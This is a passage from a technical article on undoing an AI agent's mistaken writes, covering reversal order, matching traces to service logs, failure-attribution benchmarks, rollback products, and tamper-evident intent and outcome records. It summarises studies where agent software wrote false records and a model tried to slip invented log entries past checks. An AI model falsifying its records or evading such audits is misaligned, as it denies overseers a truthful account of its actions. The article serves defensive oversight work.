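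Charging the customer again would recover the money but not exactly reverse the refund. The shop would normally need his agreement, and his statement would show both payments. Cancelling the refund while it is still pending is much simpler.

The agent may also have changed its own memory. If it saved a note that Daniel Reed, C-118, lives at 14 Mill Lane, a later run could use the note to change the address again after the shop has corrected it. Shah and Kathrotia call this kind of problem incomplete restoration. In tests they cite, data left on the model's server after an abandoned attempt changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the request no longer contained the discarded text. Rebuilding the server's stored data fixed every case.

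### The order of reversal

Working strictly backwards is the usual rule, but a different order suits this run better:

1. Stop the agent and hold C-118's parcels. Otherwise they may leave for 14 Mill Lane while someone is still reading the trace.
2. Look up the refund, and cancel it if it is pending.
3. Restore the address.
4. Restore the label files, or generate them again.
5. Restore the attachment.
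6. Close the ticket, unless the refund went through and staff need the ticket while they recover the money.
7. Send the correction, which can now tell the customer what the shop has restored and whether to expect a refund.

The address comes before the labels because `relabel.py` takes the address from the customer record. If the shop has no copies of the old labels, it can correct the record and run the script again. In strict reverse order, it would run the script while the record still had 14 Mill Lane and produce the same wrong labels.

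The full-content trace shows some of these dependencies. For example, the new address appears in the arguments of step 2 and again in the email. But the script read the customer record without a tool call, so the trace does not show that the labels depend on the address. To find that out, someone has to open `relabel.py` and check that it is the version that ran the day before.

### Edits made since the run

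Before writing the old address back, the shop should compare three values: the address before the run, the address the agent wrote and the current one.

| Current address | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 14 Mill Lane | Nobody has changed it since | Restore 9 Station Road |
| 9 Station Road | Someone has already corrected it | Nothing |
| 3 Quay Street | Someone has entered a newer address | Keep it, and check with the customer |

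In the third case, a program that simply replayed the inverse actions would replace a correct address with an outdated one. *AI Resilience Part 5*, a post from the backup company HYCU, argues that recovery means restoring what should be true now without erasing legitimate work. By that standard, the shop has to make sure C-118's record is right and also do what C-181 asked for.

The record version numbers described earlier would also protect the shop's own write if an employee changed the address just after this check.

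Files need a closer comparison. If an employee has added "leave with neighbour" to one of the six labels since the run, someone has to restore the old address without changing the rest of the label.

Other people and systems may also have acted on the agent's changes. The warehouse may have sent a parcel to 14 Mill Lane, and a nightly job may have copied the address to the accounting system. The agent did neither, so these actions are not in its trace. To find them, the shop has to work out which systems take data from the customer record and what they did between the run and the correction.

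### Joining the trace to the changed system's log

As with the earlier refund timeout, the shop has to check the payment service's log. To find the right entry, it needs a value that appears in both records. A request key, such as the idempotency key described earlier, can do this:

```
Agent's trace
  execute_tool refund_order   call_9Kx4   key rf-7731   timeout

Payment service's log
  14:03:09   refund $40.00   order 50127   key rf-7731   completed
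```

The refund went through. Looking it up by its key is possible only if the agent's software creates the key before the call and stores it on the span, and the payment service keeps the key with the refund. If the service's log has no entry for the key, the request may never have arrived, but the service may also still be processing it or may have deleted the key after a certain time.

If the customer system stores the trace identifier it receives in `traceparent`, the shop can search that system's log for every change made during the run, including changes whose spans are missing from the agent's trace. But two refunds in one run would have the same trace identifier, so the shop still needs the request key to tell them apart.

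A join can also supply the prior state. Suppose the customer system's history shows that the agent's account changed C-118's address from 9 Station Road to 14 Mill Lane. The shop could then restore the address from that entry, even if it had only the default trace. For this step, a sparse trace matched to a good change history is more useful than a detailed trace of an agent that never read the old address.

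The records often have no shared key. *The Audit Trail Mismatch*, a post on tianpan.co, describes a scenario in which a user asks an agent to email a report. The chat product, the agent, the email tool and the email provider each keep a log with its own identifiers. To find out whether the user authorised the email, three engineers have to match user or customer account numbers and approximate times, although some of the clocks differ by several hundred milliseconds. The post recommends creating one transaction identifier when the user makes the request and writing it to all four logs.

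Matching by time is least reliable for calls that time out. Suppose the payment service handles an average of two other refunds per minute, at random times, and its clock may be up to two seconds off. The agent's request lasted 30 seconds, so the matching entry could be anywhere in a 34-second window. There is a 68% chance that at least one unrelated refund is also in that window. For an address update that took 0.3 seconds, the window is 4.3 seconds, and at the same rate the chance is 13%.

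The full-content trace makes this much easier because it includes the order number and the amount. The shop can then ignore all the other refunds unless someone else refunded the same order.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, reach a similar conclusion about records in general. They rate tracing and observability platforms as giving only partial support for establishing what an agent's action caused, because auditors have to infer a lot or combine several sources. The ratings are their own judgement, and they give full marks only to the design they propose.

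### How well models find the faulty step

The seven-step run is short enough for a person to read. For longer runs, researchers have tested whether language models can find the step that caused a failure, a task called failure attribution.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This took them 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per run, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels. The researchers then gave the logs to OpenAI's GPT-4o in three ways: all at once, one step at a time, and by having it repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the error. The best method for finding the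 agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the step was right only 14.2% of the time.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find every error in an OpenTelemetry trace, instead of the decisive one. Its 148 traces come from agents that did web research or fixed software, and human annotators marked 841 errors in them. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% on the strictest measure, which requires both the right span and the right type of error. It scored 18% on the research traces and 5% on the software ones. The task was hard partly because of length. The software traces averaged more than 600,000 tokens, and three of the eight models could not take in the full input.

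Both results are from 2025, and newer methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model work out which steps used information from earlier ones, then follow those links from suspicious steps to their sources and effects. On Who&When, this found the exact step in 48.9% to 52.7% of runs, depending on the model. The links could also help someone plan a reversal, since they show which later steps relied on a wrong value.

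Deng and colleagues report even higher scores, 76.3% to 80.3%, on 300 runs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's creators made its 12,326 failed runs by inserting one error into successful runs. The inserted errors can leave clues, so the scores are less impressive than they look. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in the runs of one agent system, ALFAgent, choosing the last step that contains any reasoning identifies the error 99.7% of the time. Deng and colleagues' simplest method, giving a model the whole log at once, also scored at least 68.3% on the newer benchmark, compared with at most 17.9% on Who&When.

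Finding the step where a long run went wrong is still difficult when the failure occurred naturally. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng et al., 2026) collected 1,140 such runs, averaging 156 steps. Its best method found the exact step in 24.1% of runs and came within five steps in 37.4%. People also struggle with this task. Two annotators who independently labelled the same run chose the same step only 40.3% of the time and were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1% of cases.

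*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found that larger models were not consistently better at identifying the faulty step when simply asked for it. How a model reads the trace can matter more than its size. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), Madvil, Dym and colleagues had GPT-5.4 assess each span separately and combined those results with checks on the whole run. On TRAIL's strictest measure, this method scored 61.6% for the research traces and 63.8% for the software traces, compared with 14.6% and 1.4% when the same model read each trace all at once.

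Madvil and colleagues calculate these scores as the share of reported errors that were correct, so they do not measure how many errors the method missed. A program that correctly reported one error in each of TRAIL's 144 faulty traces would score 100% but find only 17% of the errors. A missed step is often worse than a false alarm for someone who has to undo an agent's work, because nobody will look at the missed step again.

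### What the trace has to contain

How much content a trace captures also affects these results. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared complete traces of 220 failed runs with versions that kept only the agents' outputs. Accuracy in finding the step was about 30% with the complete traces and 17% with the outputs alone. The paper also examined Who&When, which records only outputs, and concluded that a developer could not reliably identify the cause in at least 21% of its cases.

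Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, tested a fault much like the one in the Daniel Reed example. An agent system has to update a particular record, but early in the run one component picks a reference to the wrong one. Several steps later, the system follows that reference and updates the wrong record without raising an error. A final check finds the mistake. Zhu and Pu gave five models 312 traces of this kind of task, 216 of which contained a fault.

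With complete traces, the models found the step where the fault began in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases. Zhu and Pu then reduced the traces to fields they could map directly to OpenTelemetry's conventions. The models still noticed nearly every failure but found its origin in at most 0.5% of cases. Zhu and Pu chose these fields themselves, so the models might do better with a real OpenTelemetry trace that includes full content. Shah and Kathrotia used OpenTelemetry-style spans to find the first faulty step in their own test runs and also got a low score, 10.8%.

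Zhu and Pu asked models where the fault began in each run. With the OpenTelemetry fields, 99% of the answers pointed to the update of the wrong record. Those answers were wrong, but they identified the step that someone would have to undo. The test made that step easy to find because each run had only one record to update.

Models may also guess when the trace does not contain the answer. When Zhu and Pu used detailed traces that fit two origins equally well, two of the five models still named a single origin every time. A shop that uses a model to search its traces should ask for the evidence behind each answer and check it.

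### Finding the cause and listing the changes

In the Daniel Reed run, the decisive error is step 1, where the agent opened the wrong record. The correct answer on Who&When would therefore be "step 1", the only step with nothing to undo. The shop needs a list of the other six steps, and none of these benchmarks tests whether a method can produce a complete list of changes. TRAIL comes closest because it requires methods to find every error, but nearly 42% of its errors are formatting errors or failures to follow instructions, many of which would change nothing outside the conversation.

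Listing the changes may not need a language model. If the trace is complete, a program can list every tool call except those to tools that only read. It would find all six steps here, although someone would still have to look inside the script.

Knowing the cause helps the shop decide how much of the list to undo. If the agent had opened the right record and made its first mistake at step 4, by deleting the wrong attachment, the shop could keep the new address and the ticket. Misidentifying the cause can lead to an incomplete repair. If a model wrongly identified step 4 as the first mistake in the actual run, the shop might restore the attachment but leave C-118 with the wrong address.

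The answer also depends on how researchers define the cause. Chen and colleagues look for the point where failure became inevitable. If another agent had been responsible for checking the customer number before any changes and had missed the mistake, they would blame that check rather than step 1. The six changes would be the same under either definition.

### Recovery products that use agent activity

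Some backup companies now sell products that connect an agent's activity to the data it changed. Rubrik introduced one, Agent Rewind, in August 2025. According to the product brief, it records the agent's inputs, memory, prompts and tool use, and links each action to the prompt and plan that led to it. A customer can reverse the agent's changes to files, databases, configurations and code repositories.

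The restored data comes from backups, not from the trace. Rubrik's brief attributes recovery to Rubrik Security Cloud, the company's backup platform, and its "immutable snapshots", copies that nobody can alter. The activity record shows which changes the agent made, and the snapshots supply the earlier versions. Rubrik's longer explanation of the product also says that logging shows what happened but doesn't let you undo it.

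Agent Rewind later became part of a broader product, Agent Cloud. Virtualization Review's *Rubrik Debuts Agent Cloud to Monitor and Govern AI Agent Actions* (2025) reports that Agent Cloud's rollback also works through Rubrik Security Cloud. Rubrik (2026) says Agent Cloud takes in agent telemetry from OpenAI, Microsoft Copilot Studio and Amazon Bedrock. A customer can therefore get the activity record from an agent service and the old data from Rubrik.

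In the Daniel Reed run, Rubrik's snapshots could fill most of the gaps in the trace. If they covered the customer database, the attachments and the label folder, the shop could recover the old address, the deleted file and all six labels, even if the agent had never read the record. The snapshots would not unsend the email or show whether the payment service had made the refund.

Suppose the last snapshot is from 13:00, an employee corrects a label at 13:30, and the script overwrites the correction at 14:00. Restoring the 13:00 version would undo both the agent's edit and the employee's. A snapshot from just before the script ran would preserve the employee's correction. NAND Research's *Rubrik Agent Rewind* describes the product as taking snapshots of system states before agent actions. It adds that agents must expose their actions through APIs or other monitoring interfaces. If Rubrik's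 software does not observe an agent's change to a file, an ordinary scheduled backup may still contain the old version, but the shop would have to discover the change itself.

Rubrik's material is marketing and includes no test results for how accurately the product separates an agent's changes from other people's. A shop considering the product could run the seven steps on test data, then have an employee edit the address and one of the labels, and check what the rollback restores. The same test would work for competing products, such as Commvault's AgentRecover. Kovar (2026) reports in *Commvault Unveils Recovery Studio, Expands AgentRecover For AI Recovery* that Commvault expanded AgentRecover in November.

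## Records built for reversal alongside the trace

In the Daniel Reed run, the trace did not contain the deleted attachment or the old labels, and the shop had to ask the payment service what had happened to the refund. Developers can prevent such gaps by keeping the trace as it is and having the agent's software also save an action record for every write, meaning every tool call that may change something. The record contains the old value or the location of a copy, and goes to a separate store without sampling.

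### Recording one write

A wrapper, which is code that runs around each tool call, can create the records. For the address update on order 48213, it would work like this:

1. The wrapper checks a list of tools that only read. `update_address` is not on it, so the wrapper treats the call as a write.
2. It reads the order and finds the address 9 Station Road and the version number 17.
3. It saves an intent record with the planned change, the old address and a new request key, `rk-5520`. It waits until the store confirms that the record is on disk.
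4. It runs the tool and sends the request key and version number with the update. If someone has changed the order since step 2, the order system refuses the update and the wrapper starts again.
5. It reads the order again and saves an outcome record with the tool's reply and the address it found, 14 Mill Lane, now version 18.
6. Every hour, a separate program compares the records with the order system's own history.

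Many databases protect themselves in much the same way, by writing a planned change to a log before they touch the data. The order matters most when the agent's process crashes:

| Moment of the crash | What the store has | Address in the order system |
|---|---|---|
| Before step 3 | Nothing | Old |
| After step 3, before the update arrives | Intent record | Old |
| After the update, before step 5 | Intent record | New |
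| After step 5 | Both records | New |

If the shop finds an intent record with no outcome record, it knows to look up `rk-5520` in the order system. With ordinary tracing, the crash would have erased the open span. Nian and colleagues describe the general problem that a record may not show whether a step never happened or happened without being recorded. They suggest that software may need to mark explicitly when each phase starts and ends.

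The prior state that the wrapper saves depends on the action. Before deleting attachment A-17, it copies the file and stores a reference to the copy. Before creating a ticket, it records that no ticket existed, and it later adds the new number to the outcome record. It takes a snapshot of the whole label folder before running `relabel.py` because it has no way to determine in advance which files the script will change. For an email, it saves the recipient and the text to help with writing a correction.

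The wrapper records only the writes that pass through it, so an agent with the order system's password can change an order from a script without leaving a record there. The developer should give the password to the wrapper, not the agent. The hourly comparison is a second safeguard, as long as the order system logs changes from every source.

### The fields and their place in OpenTelemetry

A short schema is enough for the address update:

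| Field | Example | Record | Place in OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record type | `intent` or `outcome` | Both | Event name |
| Time, trace and span | 14:02:11 and two identifiers | Both | Standard event fields |
| Agent and conversation | `shop-assistant`, `conv-88` | Both | `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.conversation.id` |
| Request key | `rk-5520` | Both | Custom attribute |
| Sequence number and hash | 1041 and a 64-character code | Both | Custom attributes |
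| Tool and call | `update_address`, `call_7Qd2` | Intent | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id` |
| Arguments | The order number and new address | Intent | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` |
| Target | Order system, order 48213, delivery address | Intent | Custom attribute |
| Prior state | 9 Station Road, version 17 | Intent | Custom attribute with the value or a reference |
| Approval | The customer's message | Intent | Custom attribute |
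| Way to reverse it | Write the old address back | Intent | Custom attribute |
| Confirmed state | 14 Mill Lane, version 18 | Outcome | Custom attribute |

The wrapper should write these records directly to the store, for example to a database table that allows new rows but not edits, because step 3 needs a confirmation before the tool runs and OpenTelemetry's libraries do not give one. It can also send a copy as an OpenTelemetry log event linked to the tool span, for people who work in the tracing platform. At a minimum, it should put the request key on the tool span so that anyone reading the trace can find the record.

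### Sequence numbers and hash chains

The store numbers records in sequence, so a jump from 1043 to 1045 means one is missing. The numbers don't show whether a record was edited, though, and someone who deletes a record can renumber the rest.

A hash chain ties each record to all the earlier ones:

```
h_i = H(h_(i-1) || r_i)
```

Here r_i is the record at position i, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0. Suppose a log has five records and someone changes the old address in r_3. Anyone who recalculates the chain gets an h_3 that differs from the stored one. If whoever made the change also replaces h_3, the stored h_4 no longer matches.

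*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) provides a small program that does this check and reports the position of the first mismatch. The check works only if software always turns the same record into the same bytes, because one extra space changes the hash. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed logging format for agents, therefore requires a standard way of writing JSON.

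Someone who can rewrite the whole log can change r_3, recalculate h_3, h_4 and h_5, and leave a chain that passes every check. Removing r_4 and r_5 is even easier because the first three records and hashes stay the same. Ojewale and colleagues say that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the trail. But replaying it can reveal that the newest records are missing only if the auditor knows from another source how long the trail should be.

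An outside anchor provides that knowledge. If the shop sends the number 5 and the hash h_5 to another company at noon, nobody can later change or remove the first five records without causing a mismatch. Records made after noon stay unprotected until the next anchor, so an operator who anchors every ten minutes risks losing at most about ten minutes of records unnoticed.

Sharif allows for a token from a time-stamping authority, which certifies that data existed at a certain time. The shop has to keep the token outside the log, or someone could delete it along with the newest records. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that can publish a hash for each batch of records on a public ledger. According to Shah and Kathrotia, it detected edited, deleted and reordered records in tests on synthetic data.

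A digital signature shows which key signed a record, but it does not replace the anchor. A signed h_3 remains valid after someone removes r_4 and r_5, and the holder of the key can sign a false record.

| Problem | Hash chain alone | Chain with an outside anchor | Comparison with the changed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits an old record | Detects it, unless the person recalculates the chain | Detects it | Detects it if the system kept its history |
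| Someone removes the newest records | Misses it | Detects it for anchored records | Detects it |
| The software never recorded an action | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it |
| The software recorded a false outcome | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it |

### Records that were wrong from the start

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, demonstrated the cases in the last two rows with aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to aider's record of its own work, then made the software write false records. In 14 runs the record left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it included a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

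Careful reading did not make up for this. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and asked readers whether anyone had tampered with them. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Groups of three people deciding by majority vote flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

A second record worked much better. In Dai and colleagues' test environment, a program outside the agent's control logged every message to and from the model, every process that started and every file that changed. They then compared this log with the agent's record, counting items found only in the log as omissions and items found only in the agent's record as inventions. Using rules fixed before the runs, they found 64 of 66 alterations. The check for inventions raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

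The comparison also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model requested several at once, SWE-agent refused the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. Its records lacked tool calls for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs. The refused calls changed nothing, so there was nothing to undo, but readers could not have told from the records that any calls were missing.

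In another test, the software showed the model a false "tests passed" message and wrote it in the record, and the log of model traffic contained the same message. In all 11 runs where the tests had failed, the process log still showed that the test program had ended with an error. Similarly, if a tool always returns "updated", an order system's history can show whether the order actually changed.

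Dai and colleagues also had a model try to get invented entries past the checks. Newly written text failed in all 65 attempts, but copying a genuine sentence worked until they let each item in the outside log match only one item in the record. The hourly comparison needs the same rule, so if the records show two $40 refunds, the payment service's history must also show two.

These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes on machines the researchers controlled. Making the same comparison for an agent that works through external services would require each service's history, which some services don't provide. The outside log recorded which files changed, but even it was not designed to restore their old contents.

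Few agent systems have such protection. Wang and colleagues grade traces as logged, tamper-evident, or attested (backed by a verifiable statement of origin). None of the system descriptions in their 2026 survey establishes either of the two higher grades. They worked from selected publications, so a product may have protection that its paper omits. Dai and colleagues examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check. The other three kept append-only logs, but each framework writes its own log.

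### Research designs for fuller records

Shah and Kathrotia published the most detailed design in November. It creates a record whenever the agent's software moves information from one place to another. There are eight kinds of transfer, including reading a tool's output, shortening a long conversation, saving a memory, acting, rolling back and delegating. A wrapper writes the record before the change takes effect, in a store that the agent cannot edit. The common format has six groups of fields:

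- the type of transfer, its time and the previous record's hash
- the component that acted, the person responsible, the approval and how often the agent has used it
- the inputs, with a hash of each and labels for how trustworthy and sensitive it is
- the outputs, described in the same way
- the checks that ran and any instructions still in force
- for actions and rollbacks, identifiers of snapshots of the environment, the conversation and the agent's memory

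The snapshot identifiers come closest to what a reversal needs, because a snapshot taken just before a write contains the prior state. Existing OpenTelemetry spans include the time, the component's role and the call identifier, but not the trust labels, the number of times an approval was used or the link to a snapshot.

Creating a record took a median of 12 to 22 millionths of a second for seven kinds of transfer and 82 for shortening a conversation. The average record was 524 bytes. Shah and Kathrotia then removed groups of fields to see which ones helped to find the first faulty step in their 120 faulty runs:

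| Version of the record | Faulty steps found |
|---|---|
| Complete | 98.3% |
| Without comparisons of text before and after shortening | 83.3% |
| Without approvals and snapshot links | 65.0% |
| Without links between inputs and outputs | 48.3% |

The links between inputs and outputs mattered most. In the Daniel Reed run, such links could have shown that the email used the new address from the wrong record. The researchers planted faults that their format was meant to expose, as in the comparison against OpenTelemetry. They tested whether the records reveal a fault, not whether someone could restore the old state from them. They also assumed that the operator was honest.

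Nian and colleagues reported the 8.3-millisecond delay for Aegis, their program for checking tool calls before they run. The slowest 1% of checks took at least 23 milliseconds. Aegis works with 14 agent frameworks and saves the tool's name, full arguments, output, time and the decision to allow or block the call. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Aegis signs and chains its records, but they do not include the prior state. Nian and colleagues prove that if a log format lacks a field that a rule depends on, no number of logged events makes the rule checkable. Similarly, an old address cannot be restored from records that omit it, however many there are.

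Ojewale and colleagues instead track the model itself through training, testing, approval, release and changes to its settings. Nian and colleagues object that this trail does not cover tool calls, retries or delegation. The trail would still help the shop identify which version of the agent was live when wrong addresses began to appear, and so which other runs to check. The published library is a proof of concept. Ojewale and colleagues leave confidentiality to whoever deploys it and report no measurements of its speed.

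### Draft standards

Several people have submitted formats for agent records to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The drafts below are individual proposals that the IETF has not adopted, and each version expires after six months.

Sharif's draft, revised in August, comes closest to the intent record. Each entry has to state whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. In systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, an entry must exist before the agent changes anything outside itself. Someone who wants to undo an action could misread an entry written beforehand, because the outcome "success" then means only that the agent had permission to go ahead. The stored hashes of inputs and outputs could also mislead them. Hashes protect personal data but cannot be used to restore an earlier value, such as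 an address, so developers would have to put a reference to the prior state in the free-form `action_detail` field.

In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), the user's software, the agent and the outside service each write their own records. These are linked by shared identifiers based on the same trace context that carries `traceparent`. If the shop's order system took part, its records would work for the comparison in step 6. The September draft keeps the main audit store separate from the agent, because an agent's own records cannot settle a dispute with an outsider. Emirdag (2026) similarly argues that an operator can change any log that only the operator holds, and proposes that an independent party keep the records.

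*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format for the conversation itself, but that version of the draft expired in August. Another draft submitted to the IETF describes signed receipts for file writes, API calls and commands. With so many competing proposals, a developer who needs records now would do better to store them in a simple private schema and convert them later.

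### Storage, delay and sensitive data

Storage is the easiest objection to answer, because an agent usually reads far more than it writes. Of the shop's 10,000 runs a month, 3,000 include a write. Assuming two writes in each of those, with an intent record and an outcome record for each write, the shop would store 12,000 records a month. At 524 bytes each, they take up 6.3 megabytes, compared with about 250 megabytes for the traces at 25 kilobytes per run. Copies of old files take more space, but an agent that rewrites a 200 KB price list every hour produces only 144 megabytes of old versions a month, which is still cheap to store. For an agent that edits video, the shop would want storage that saves only the changed parts.

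Most of the delay comes from looking up the old value, a step the published measurements leave out. If each lookup takes 0.2 seconds, reading the order before and after the update adds 0.4 seconds, which few customers would notice in a run where each model call takes several seconds. But an agent that changes 10,000 prices one at a time would spend an extra 67 minutes on lookups, so the wrapper should export all the old prices in one request before the batch starts.

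Privacy is a harder problem, because the store would collect data that people wanted removed, such as former addresses and deleted documents. As with the reversible tokens described earlier, the shop can keep the old values apart from the chained log, so that deleting a value does not break the chain. Sharif's draft similarly includes an entry that replaces erased content. But once the old value is deleted, the record can no longer be used to reverse the change.

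The shop therefore has to decide how long each kind of change should stay reversible. Ninety days may be enough for delivery addresses, but an accounting error may not be noticed until the end of the year. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established which privacy methods leave enough detail for an audit.

### When the record cannot be written

If the store is unavailable at step 3, the wrapper must either hold the write back or let it go ahead without a record. If the store works 99.9% of the time and the shop's 6,000 monthly writes are spread evenly, about six writes a month would fall during an outage. Holding back six writes is worthwhile if one of them would have deleted the only copy of a document. An outage lasting a whole afternoon would hold back far more writes.

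As with the earlier audit rule, the choice can differ from tool to tool. `delete_attachment` can wait, while an urgent tool such as `block_card` should continue and alert an employee. For `update_address`, the wrapper can save the record on the local disk and continue, because the order system's history also has the old address. The local copy protects against a network fault but not the loss of the machine, so it suits agents on permanent servers better than those on temporary ones. For high-risk systems, Sharif's draft would rule out continuing without any record.

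If step 5 fails, the tool has already run, so stopping the agent cannot undo the change. But the wrapper can block further writes to the same order until it has saved the outcome. Otherwise the next intent record might be based on an unconfirmed state.

Waiting for the store could also let an attacker block all of the agent's changes by flooding the store with events. Shah and Kathrotia list flooding as a problem they leave open. Limiting how many records each agent can create and reserving capacity for urgent tools would help.

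### Adding to the trace or keeping a separate record

A second store means more software to maintain, more permissions to manage and another place to search. For developers who already have good traces, a few extra attributes may be enough. The tool span already has the time, the tool and the call identifier. Adding the target, the request key and a reference to the old version takes little code, and an investigator can then find the action, its cause and the target's prior state in one place. Shah and Kathrotia note that software can send their records as spans through existing tracing systems.

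*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that organises records an agent already produces. The tool, published in August, runs beside OpenAI's Codex and captures its messages and tool calls. It groups these into units of work, such as a command with its output, and then into phases such as inspecting, editing and checking. Labelled links show which action used, produced or checked each file, so a reviewer can start from a changed file and work back to the command that changed it.

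In one of the two case studies, Codex analysed air-quality data, and the reviewer could trace a plot back through a failed script and its repair to the source file. In the other, Codex added a function to a Python library, then found and fixed a case that its first, passing tests had missed. The final code showed one finished function, but the graph showed two separate edits with their own tests, so a person who wanted to undo only the later edit could find it there.

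Kim and colleagues did not measure how accurate the links are or whether reviewers worked faster. A language model infers the groups and links, which may be incomplete or wrong, so the tool keeps the raw records available for checking. Codex's hooks may miss some kinds of tool call, so the tool also copies the full session transcript. A reviewer can use the graph to find the command that overwrote a file, but can't recover the old version unless it was saved.

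Nian and colleagues argue that observability is not enough, because a dashboard can show prompts and tool names but omit approvals and callers and lack protection against alteration. Whether reversal needs separate records depends more on whether another system already keeps the old values. A coding agent that works in a Git repository, which stores every committed version of each file, may need only the commit identifier on its spans, provided it commits before each risky edit. Similarly, if an order system keeps a complete change history, the main thing to add is the request key.

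A separate record is worth keeping when the old value would otherwise be lost, as with a deleted attachment or a file outside version control. It is also worth keeping when the team samples its traces or deletes them after 14 days, or when the people who can edit the trace store might later have to answer for what the agent did. A team can mix the two approaches by tool, for example by putting request keys on every write span and saving full intent and outcome records only for `delete_attachment`, `refund_order` and `run_command`.
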